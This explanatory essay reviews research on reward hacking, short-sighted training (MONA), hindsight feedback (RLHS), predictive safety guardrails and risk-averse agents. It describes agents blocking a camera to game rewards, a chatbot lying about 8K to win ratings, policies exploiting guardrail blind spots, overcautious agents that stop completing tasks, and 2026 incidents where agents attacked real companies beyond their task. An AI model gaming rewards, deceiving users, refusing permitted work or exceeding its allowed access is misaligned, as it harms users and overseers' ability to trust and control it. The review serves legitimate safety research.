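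The third experiment allowed longer plans. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earned 1 point per box and lost 0.01 per step, and a camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push in both and score twice. For the approval term, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the value of each situation under a policy that did the job as intended. They then added random noise to imitate an overseer with poor foresight, and varied how many steps of real reward the agent took into account.

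With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent did the job as intended. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera. With noisier approval, the one-step agent failed more often, and the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well. Even with a lot of noise, at some horizon the agent performed well without blocking the camera, but a developer who can't recognise this hack would have trouble finding that horizon by experiment. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, longer horizons were safe.

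Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the job, but it avoided the hack better than with very noisy approval, so a bad forecaster can be worse than none. The experiment does not show whether noisy foresight favours predictable actions, because the noise had the same spread in every situation.

In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues started with a neural network that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA stopped it from doing so, which shows that the method can remove an existing hack as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

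*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the main camera result against the released data for neural-network agents. Ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of runs and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA ended with reward hacking in 0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. This check confirms the published contrast but does not independently repeat the training.

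Heath then replaced the calculated approval with a learned one, the difference between one classifier's estimate of the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and another's estimate of the probability that it belonged to a hack. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The classifiers also learned from examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer doesn't know what to look for.

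In these experiments, a language model supplied the approval in the programming and loan tasks, and a calculation or a classifier supplied it in the camera task. The results are good evidence that cutting the link to later rewards can stop multi-step hacks. Because none of the approval came from people, they are weaker evidence about how well human foresight could guide an agent.

### Move 37

Top players first thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a blunder, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues use the move to illustrate a drawback of their method, MONA. A human overseer could not have foreseen how good the move was, so an agent trained with MONA would struggle to learn it. They accept that MONA rules out both good and bad strategies that nobody understands.

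An overseer can reject such a move without being timid or irrational. Suppose that one baffling move in 20 raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and the others each lower it by 5. An overseer who can't tell them apart should expect a baffling move to lower the chance by 4.25 points on average, and so should reject them all. As with shrinkage, these ratings are the best possible with the information available, but an overseer who follows them rejects every brilliant move.

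An overseer who had watched a Go program win hundreds of games might reasonably approve moves they don't understand. This trust is safe because the rules of Go define winning exactly, so the program can't pass off a loss as a win. Few other tasks have such a reliable measure of success. When the measure is flawed, a strategy the overseer doesn't understand may score highly because it is a real discovery or because it exploits the flaw, and the overseer often can't tell which.

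The experiments do not measure how much performance MONA would lose in this way. In all of them, an overseer could understand the intended solution, so a well-behaved agent did not need anything like move 37. In the camera task, understanding the solution takes no expertise. A fair measurement would need a task whose best solution the overseer could not understand, and a reliable way to confirm afterwards that the solution was good.

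Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose failures people might not notice. In 2025 they advised against using it for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

### Between foresight and results

The overseer doesn't have to rely on unaided judgement. Farquhar and colleagues describe six sources of approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

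| Source of approval | What can earn approval |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task personally | Steps that would help the overseer |
| The overseer estimates how useful a step is if the agent continues | Steps whose use the overseer can see |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Steps whose payoff that forecaster can see |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and the result counts | Also hacks that the overseer might complete without noticing |
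| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Any hack, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

This protection can easily disappear when approval depends on results. In one experiment on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues rated the agent's first step by the reward a frozen model earned when it finished the task. The training was as short-sighted as before, so the agent could not set up its own later decisions. But it learned to influence the frozen model's decisions instead, and the reward hacking returned.

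No experiment appears to have tested MONA with the kind of learned outcome predictor used in model-based evaluation, so its place in this range has to be inferred. It probably depends on what the predictor learns from. A model that imitates engineers' judgements shares most of their blind spots and so belongs near the top of the table, unlike a model that learns from results. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses known outcomes to train predictors that see only the information available at the forecast date. It contrasts this with using language-model judges, which only re-examine the information the predictor already had and can pass on their own biases. Results add new information, but a predictor can also learn from them links between actions and rewards that no overseer understands.

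A predictor like this resembles the prediction market in the table. Traders might correctly forecast that an action will earn a high reward without anyone telling the overseer that the reward comes from cheating. As the predictor becomes more accurate, approval based on its forecasts should become more like approval based on results, and MONA's protection should weaken.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds a policy that maximises total reward. They offer this as proof that short-sighted training can match ordinary training. But if the reward is flawed, a policy that maximises it will exploit the flaw. In the camera task, an overseer who perfectly forecast the recorded reward and based approval on it would approve of blocking the camera.

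The protection could fade long before the forecasts are perfect. Suppose the maintenance agent can make the crash log less detailed, which looks like housekeeping but causes the log to miss many later crashes. An engineer sees no benefit in this change and scores it 0, but it would score 0.40 if measured by recorded crashes. The agent's best honest option is a backup, which the predictor correctly scores at 0.10. If the predictor has learned a fraction q of the change's effect on recorded crashes, it scores the change at 0.40q, so the agent prefers the change to the backup once q exceeds 0.25.

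Updating the predictor with real results, as Lin and colleagues did, could make this worse. Updating works well when the measured result is what the developer wants. But if an agent can tamper with the measurement, the same updates would train the predictor to predict good measured results from tampering.

Accuracy could also improve safety if the overseer can read the forecast and decide how good the predicted outcome is. If the forecast included "the log will no longer record most crashes", the engineer would have a good reason to refuse. The danger is greatest when the predictor outputs only a number, or when an automatic scorer counts the recorded crashes in the forecast.

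### The case for hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that asking people to foresee results is itself the problem. They criticise reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's responses and training makes highly rated responses more likely. If a rating depends on what the evaluator expects to happen, the model can raise the rating by making the evaluator too optimistic.

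Their main example is a shopping chatbot. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none on sale has it. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. A dishonest one claims a certain model has 8K, and the customer expects a purchase worth up to 1. The purchase is really worth −1, but a customer who rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation doesn't know that yet.

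Liang and colleagues express the difference as two averages of the customer's utility:

foresight value = average over the states of the world that the evaluator believes possible after the conversation

hindsight value = average over the states that a separate world model considers possible

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated customer acts on the advice, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing a simulated result. The conversation can change the evaluator's beliefs, but it can't influence the world model if the developer keeps the conversation out of that model's input.

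In the experiments, language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters played the chatbot, and a 70-billion-parameter model played the customer, the evaluator and the world model. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, while the customer had to ask about the features. For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training and tested the chatbots on 1,200 other cases. A purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

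| Feedback used to train the 7-billion-parameter chatbot | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated hindsight, large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated hindsight, the chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers were very satisfied with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but they would have done much better to buy nothing. Training on simulated hindsight made the advice useful on average, even when the much weaker model produced the simulation. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

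They also tested two 8-billion-parameter chatbots on 200 people, who shopped for products that had to meet an assigned requirement. Right after the conversation, people rated the immediate-feedback chatbot 3.74 out of 5 and the hindsight chatbot 3.69. After they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the immediate-feedback chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight chatbot's was 3.71. The average utility was −0.16 with immediate feedback and 0.43 with hindsight. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64% with immediate feedback and 23% with hindsight. The benefit carried over from simulated customers to real people, at least for simple purchases.

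The "hindsight" in RLHS is still a forecast, because the evaluator judges outcomes that a world model predicts. This makes RLHS a form of model-based evaluation, limited by what the world model can simulate rather than by what the evaluator can foresee. Advice that baffles the evaluator could therefore earn a high rating if the simulation showed that it worked.

Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, because its words do not influence them. The chatbot therefore can't persuade the world model, but it could still exploit errors the model already makes. If the simulation wrongly gave every expensive television 8K resolution, the chatbot could learn to recommend expensive televisions. The good result with the weaker world model suggests that such errors did little harm in this task, where the main question was whether a product had a listed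 feature.

### What the two sides dispute

Both sides agree that an agent can manipulate an overseer's forecast. Farquhar and colleagues name flattery as a hack that MONA cannot prevent, because it needs only a single step. They reply that RLHS fixes single-step hacks with feedback that encourages multi-step ones, and they cite the frozen-model experiment as an example. For future systems, they would rather keep foresight and use other forms of oversight against deception within a step. The two sides therefore disagree about which problem developers will find easier to fix as agents become more capable: overseers who believe false promises, or results that look better than they are.

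The two sets of experiments can't settle whether hindsight or foresight is better, because they involve different kinds of result. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, so showing the evaluator the result exposes the lie. In the programming task, the result was misleading, since a program that passes all of its tests looks like a success. An evaluator who saw that result would have rated the trivial tests more highly. Hindsight seems preferable when the true result is easy to check and the agent can't tamper with it, and foresight when people can judge the steps better than the result.

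A direct comparison would train agents on the same task with each kind of feedback. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) comes close. It trained a language-model agent using scores for its individual steps, assigned either with or without information about what happened next. Both versions started with 77 successes on 128 tasks. After three updates, the version with hindsight had 72 and the other had 70, and after six updates the figures were reversed. With one run of each version and so few updates, the test could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. It also measured how well the agents learned, not whether they learned to cheat.

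### Legible, or only convincing

MONA's safety argument relies on the overseer understanding why an action should work, but the training rewards a high rating, and an overseer can rate an action highly without that understanding. The customer who heard that a television had 8K resolution found the advice clear and had a sensible reason to follow it. But the reason was false, and advice is legible only if the customer understands a real reason to follow it, so this advice looked good without being legible.

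Training on an overseer's ratings can widen this gap, just as training on a learned predictor's scores leads to model exploitation, because both consistently overrate some actions. Asking the agent to explain itself may help the overseer understand a good action, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can also make single-step hacks more likely. An explanation is more useful if the overseer can check it against something the agent doesn't control, such as the manufacturer's specifications.

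Comparing ratings made before and after the result is known can show whether an overseer overrates or underrates actions. In the shopping study, the average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by 1.09 points once people knew what they had bought, so its advice had looked better than it was. Move 37 looked like a blunder at first and was later judged brilliant. A developer could collect both ratings for a sample of actions whose results are trustworthy, and keep the later ratings out of training so that they don't reward the agent for gaming results.

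## Whether predictable actions are safer, and at what cost

People who would accept the loss of a move 37 usually do so for the sake of safety. Their argument has four premises:

1. Serious harm comes mostly from consequences that nobody foresaw.
2. The predictor's uncertainty picks out the actions that could have such consequences.
3. An agent that avoids those actions is left with ones whose forecasts are right.
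4. The harm avoided is greater than the good forgone.

If any of these is false, a preference for predictable actions could make an agent less capable without making it safer.

### Harms nobody foresaw and harms nobody counted

Many accidents with computers come from unforeseen consequences. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that changes the whole computer's version of Python to get a Python project running. The project then works, so the change looks like a success. But other software depended on the old version, and the owner may have to reinstall the operating system.

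A predictable action can still be harmful, and an agent may know that it is. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish mistakes, where an AI system does not know that its output will cause harm, from misalignment, where it knows this and acts against the developer's intent. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misalignment or deliberate misuse, because testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well when nobody is trying to defeat them. By severe harm they mean damage to humanity as a whole. For smaller accidents, such as a broken billing system, unforeseen consequences may well be the main problem.

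A correct forecast prevents harm only if the scorer counts that harm. This weakens a defender's reply that the agent's own knowledge doesn't matter as long as the harm appears in the outcome predictor's forecasts and the people who read them can see it. If the score counts only free disk space, deleting the only copy of last year's invoices gets full marks and no uncertainty penalty. Compressing them with an unfamiliar tool would be much better for the company, but the result is less certain, so the penalty pushes the agent toward deletion.

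Language models can also know about a harm and fail to act on that knowledge. According to *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), models often answer correctly that a command to erase a computer's files is dangerous, then run such commands when they act as agents. Better forecasts would not fix this. The paper's remedy is a separate model that reviews each proposed action.

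Predictability therefore gives an overseer the chance to refuse a harmful action, but someone still has to recognise the harm and refuse.

### Whether forecasts can pick out the danger

A predictor can be confident and wrong, as with the crash log that switched off at night, or very uncertain about a harmless experiment. The usual reply is that an imperfect warning signal can still be useful. A smoke alarm that sometimes goes off for burnt toast is worth having, because a false alarm does little harm.

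The closest evidence for language-model agents comes from predictive guardrails, which forecast the outcome of an agent's next action and block the action or send it back for revision if they predict harm. They don't act on the predictor's uncertainty, so they test the safety argument only indirectly. An uncertainty penalty might catch some harms that these forecasts miss, but it would probably be even worse at distinguishing exploration from danger, because it doesn't depend on what might go wrong.

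SafePred, a guardrail built by Chen and colleagues, uses a language model to predict how an agent's proposed action will affect the screen immediately and the task in the longer term. The model compares both effects with written safety rules. If the predicted violations are serious enough, the agent receives an explanation and a suggested alternative, and tries again. The agent, based on GPT-4o, worked on two sets of tasks. OS-Harm contains desktop jobs in which the agent may meet planted malicious instructions or misbehave on its own. In WASP, attackers plant instructions on GitHub and Reddit pages.

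| Guardrail | OS-Harm: obeyed safety rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: obeyed safety rules | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard, which does not forecast | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

With SafePred, both safety and task completion rose. This makes sense for planted instructions, because an agent that ignores them can continue its assigned task. The general safety prompt, which encourages caution without guidance, had a different effect on the 44 OS-Harm tasks where the harm would come later. It raised compliance from 93.2% to 100% but cut completion from 22.7% to 2.3% (one task).

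Those 44 tasks are the best test of whether forecasts prevent unforeseen harm, and they provide little evidence that forecasts do. Chen and colleagues give SafePred's completion rate on them as 35%, but that is its rate on all 100 OS-Harm tasks. Their other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 with no guardrail. It obeyed the rules on 44 tasks with SafePred, up from 41 without it. Most of the overall improvement came on tasks with immediate risks.

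The results depended a good deal on the quality of the predictor. Smaller models without special training often classed reasonable exploration as high risk. With one of them as the guardrail, the agent completed only 19% of the OS-Harm tasks, fewer than with no guardrail. Weak predictors like these bias the agent toward familiar actions and against steps that would have taught it something.

Most of SafePred's failures occur when it judges a forecast. It sometimes treats suspicious text on the screen as a general warning and fails to separate real danger from harmless background. Chen and colleagues add that if the safety rules are vague, even an accurate forecast may not match what people mean by harm.

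### A faster guardrail, and a harder test

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written forecast with a compact numerical summary of the run so far. It predicts how the next action would change the summary, then estimates both the immediate danger and the danger that has built up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a work folder and later create a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the file. DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took at least seven seconds in the same tests.

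The tests used recorded runs from four collections. The detection rate is the share of dangerous runs in which the guardrail raised an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe runs in which it did.

| Collection | DreamGuard: detection | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: detection | SafePred: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
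| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard's developers trained it and set its alarm thresholds on SafetyDrift. On the other collections it missed about a quarter of the dangerous runs and raised more false alarms, so its main weakness is that it generalises poorly to unfamiliar tasks. This is a serious problem for the safety argument, which relies on the predictor most when an action is unfamiliar. SafePred's low detection rates suggest that its forecasts are less reliable than the earlier compliance rates imply. They don't directly contradict its own good results, because here it only labelled recorded runs and could not help an agent revise its plan.

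In a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 72.92% and kept useful task performance at 90.38%. It stops actions without proposing replacements, so a false alarm can end a legitimate task. A monitor can also reach a high detection rate by stopping nearly everything. A version of DreamGuard trained without the first stage caught every dangerous run in ASSE-Security but also raised an alarm in 92% of the safe ones.

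Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, looked for the stage at which such systems go wrong. They compared agents without forecasts, agents that could ask for a forecast, and agents whose actions had to pass a forecast-based check. The tasks were digital office work, scored from 0 to 100 for safety and completion, and simulated household jobs. These are the results without forecasts and with the compulsory check:

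| Agent | Office safety score | Office completion score | Household jobs confirmed complete and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

In office work, the check made all four agents safer, though it meant processing more than six times as much text. In the household jobs, it helped only one of them.

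When agents could choose whether to request a forecast, forecasts helped little. GPT-5.6-Terra requested one in a quarter of its office runs and changed its next action after 88% of the forecasts, but none of the changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Some agents went ahead without checking further because a forecast predicted zero risk, so forecasts can also make agents less careful.

The forecasts were often unreliable about later steps. Predictors tended to miss a larger share of dangerous actions the further ahead those actions were, even when overall accuracy held up. Accuracy is a poor guide because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are dangerous, a predictor that calls every action safe is right 95% of the time. Looking ahead is especially hard in this test because the predictor also has to guess what the agent will do next.

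Zhao and colleagues reversed the forecasts given to the Qwen agent and its check, so that safe actions looked dangerous and dangerous ones looked safe. The safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with genuine forecasts, but completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score alone is not enough to tell whether a guardrail predicts harm or just obstructs the agent.

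### What gets past the check

Even if a guardrail removes the obviously doubtful actions, the forecasts for the remaining actions may be wrong. A policy trained against the check would learn to exploit the model by proposing harmful actions that the predictor confidently rates as safe. An agent rewarded for accurate forecasts could also make its forecasts come true by locking out the engineers.

The defence is that the remaining forecasts only need to be better than the ones the agent would otherwise have relied on. For example, the guarantee behind uncertainty penalties limits the loss if the error estimates hold, even if no forecast is exact. Developers can also replace some forecasts with real trials.

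But knowing exactly what the next action will do may not be enough to prevent violations. Zhao and colleagues ran each of the Qwen agent's proposed actions in a separate copy of the environment and reported the actual result. The safety score was 84.7 and the completion score 78.3, no better than with ordinary forecasts. Some violations came later in the run, after every checked step had looked acceptable.

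### When the sure thing is worth it

Suppose one action gives a sure gain of 1. Another has a 90% chance of gaining 5 and a 10% chance of losing L. The gamble's average result is

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × L = 4.5 − 0.1L

which equals 1 when L is 35. If the possible loss is smaller than that, always choosing the sure gain makes things worse on average, although the gamble goes wrong one time in ten. For most everyday decisions, where a failure costs about as much as a success brings in, the sure thing is a bad bargain.

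The best reply is that developers seldom know the probability of a serious failure. With a 1% chance of loss, the break-even L rises to 395, and with a 20% chance it falls to 15. If L is 100, the gamble averages 3.95 when it fails 1% of the time and −5.5 when it fails 10% of the time. Twenty trials without a failure would not settle which rate is right, because even at a 10% failure rate there is a 12% chance of seeing no failures. When the loss could be very large and there are few records, it is reasonable to keep to the familiar action until developers know more about the risk.

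This is an argument for caution about large losses, and penalising all variation is a crude way to achieve that. An even chance of 0 or 10 has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so subtracting one standard deviation from the average gives a score of 0. A sure gain of 1 scores higher, although the gamble's worst result is only 1 lower and its best is 9 higher.

A different rule counts losses double and leaves gains alone:

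| Action | Average result | Average minus one standard deviation | Average with losses counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even chance of 0 or 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 90% chance of 0, 10% chance of gaining 30 | 3 | −6 | 3 |
| 90% chance of gaining 6, 10% chance of losing 24 | 3 | −6 | 0.6 |

The last two actions have the same average and standard deviation, so a penalty on spread scores them equally. One resembles a research project that usually achieves nothing but occasionally succeeds, and the other resembles a shortcut that usually works but occasionally does real damage. Only the rule aimed at losses accepts the research project and rejects the shortcut. To use that rule, the designers must decide what counts as a loss, for example anything worse than leaving the system alone.

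### Risk-averse but not timid

Another way to limit dangerous gambles is to give the agent a curved utility function. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, train language models toward

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is an amount of money in dollars. An agent with this function values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it prefers a sure $40. It still takes a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

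The curve is very steep for losses. By the formula, a 1% chance of losing $500 is as bad as a certain loss of about $91. The curve is also nearly flat for large gains, so a 10% chance of any prize, however large, is worth less than a sure $11. An agent that valued scientific discoveries this way would give up almost every project with a small chance of a major discovery.

The curve is deliberately flat because it is meant to apply to resources the AI itself controls. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that an AI with bad goals but a strong aversion to risk would rather accept a modest payment for cooperating than attempt a rebellion that would probably fail. The AI could still be willing to take sensible risks in its work.

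It may be hard to make a model risk-averse without making it too cautious. In the two Gemma models that Dhoot and colleagues trained, risk aversion carried over strongly to decisions about computing time and more weakly to decisions about lives saved and a user's money. The description they trained on includes the sentence "I am risk-averse, not timid", yet the larger model was too cautious on every question close to the intended break-even point. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), an earlier test of whether language models adjust their caution to the stakes, reports irrational choices in both low-risk and high-risk situations.

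### What caution costs

The most obvious drawback of favouring predictable actions is lost discoveries. Shah and colleagues point out that less exploration during training makes an AI less likely to find ways of cheating its reward, but also less likely to find creative solutions. An AI trained with MONA misses some good strategies for the same reason.

A less visible drawback of choosing predictable actions is that the agent never learns how well the alternatives work. Suppose a patch is worth 0.61, and a new kind of repair is equally likely to be worth 0.30 or 0.90. The new repair averages 0.60, so an agent facing its last crash should apply the patch. But if 20 more crashes will follow, and one trial is enough to show what the new repair is worth, the agent should try it. The trial gives up only 0.01 on average, and it has a 50% chance of letting the agent gain 0.29 on each later crash,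 for an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.29 × 20 = 2.9.

In general, a trial is worth running if

N × p × g > c

where N is the number of later uses, p is the chance that the new option proves better, g is how much better it would then be each time, and c is the expected cost of the trial. (This assumes that one trial gives a clear answer.) A score based on the action's own outcome includes the cost but leaves out everything to the left of the sign. An uncertainty penalty makes the omission worse, because the agent has the most to learn from the actions it is most uncertain about.

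Caution can also make behaviour too uniform, and the safest action for each company can be dangerous if they all take it. Suppose 1,000 companies use copies of the same agent to maintain their billing systems, and every copy applies the same familiar patch. If there is a 1% chance that the patch has a hidden flaw that brings the systems down, the expected number of failures is 10. The expected number would be the same if the companies used different repairs that each failed independently 1% of the time. But the shared patch has a 1% chance of bringing down all 1,000 systems together, which is practically impossible with independent failures.

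These drawbacks also depend on the quality of the training data. A strong preference for familiar behaviour kept simulated robots upright even with false rewards. But when the recorded behaviour was poor, NEUBAY often did better without a penalty.

### Where caution pays

The case for caution is strongest when an action can't be undone. If a trial of the new repair had an even chance of permanently destroying the billing records, a loss of 10, the expected loss of 5 would exceed the 2.9 that the trial is worth. Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI development as a whole. For most risks, they recommend releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. They reject that approach for severe harms, because waiting for the first example would mean letting a severe harm happen.

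Caution also makes sense when the score is an imperfect measure of what people want. The less a developer trusts the score, the more reason they have to suspect that a strange action with a very high score exploits a scoring mistake rather than being a discovery.

An agent has much less reason to avoid strange ideas when they can be tested with little effort and scored exactly. A program that checks a mathematical proof line by line will reject an invalid proof however convincing it looks, so a failed attempt wastes only some computing time. The same applies to rewriting software on a disposable copy with a thorough set of tests. An agent should be free to try unpredictable things there, provided it cannot tamper with the tests or reach anything outside the copy.

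### Agents that left their tests

In 2025 it was easier to argue that an agent's overcaution would do more harm than the accidents it prevented. Shah and colleagues wrote that the models of the time could not cause severe harm even if they tried, but warned that this might soon change. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded that December, Rohin Shah said he expected researchers to foresee problems and be able to work on them in advance.

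Several incidents in 2026 cast doubt on this view. Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a larger case, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face although they recognised that it was outside their task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

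None of this comes close to what Shah and colleagues call severe harm. The testers asked the models to break into computers, and Anthropic's models ran without its products' usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. So the incidents don't refute the claim that the models of 2025 could not cause a catastrophe.

The incidents do weaken the broader belief that mistakes by current agents are small, contained and quickly noticed. The damage reached companies that had nothing to do with the tests. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this serious, and the company says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences can be. One of its four cases happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it and the company found it only in August. A developer who relies on spotting and correcting problems should now assume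 that losses could be larger and take longer to notice.

It is much less clear that a preference for predictable actions would have prevented the incidents. One Claude model correctly recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were exceeding their task. In both cases the agents could foresee harm to outsiders but gave it too little weight, and a more certain forecast would not have made them give it more.

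Another Claude model kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task. An outcome predictor built from the same model might have been just as confident, in which case an uncertainty penalty would have been close to zero. Some of Anthropic's monitoring tools would have failed in a similar way, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the situation as having no real stakes.

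A rule aimed at large losses would have been more likely to stop the agent, provided it made the agent allow for being wrong. Suppose success in the test is worth 1, breaking into a real company counts as a loss of 1,000, and the agent must assume at least a 5% chance that its target is real. The expected loss is then at least 50, far more than the possible gain of 1, so the agent should stop and ask. This doesn't require it to avoid unusual methods in general.

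The incidents also complicate the advice to experiment freely where tests risk little, because all of Anthropic's cases began in places that were supposed to be isolated. In the repair example, a trial on a disposable copy was worth 2.9. If there is a 1% chance that the copy is still connected to the live billing system, and a connected trial would do 1,000 in damage, the expected loss is 10, which is more than the trial is worth. The engineers should check the connection before they let the agent try anything new.
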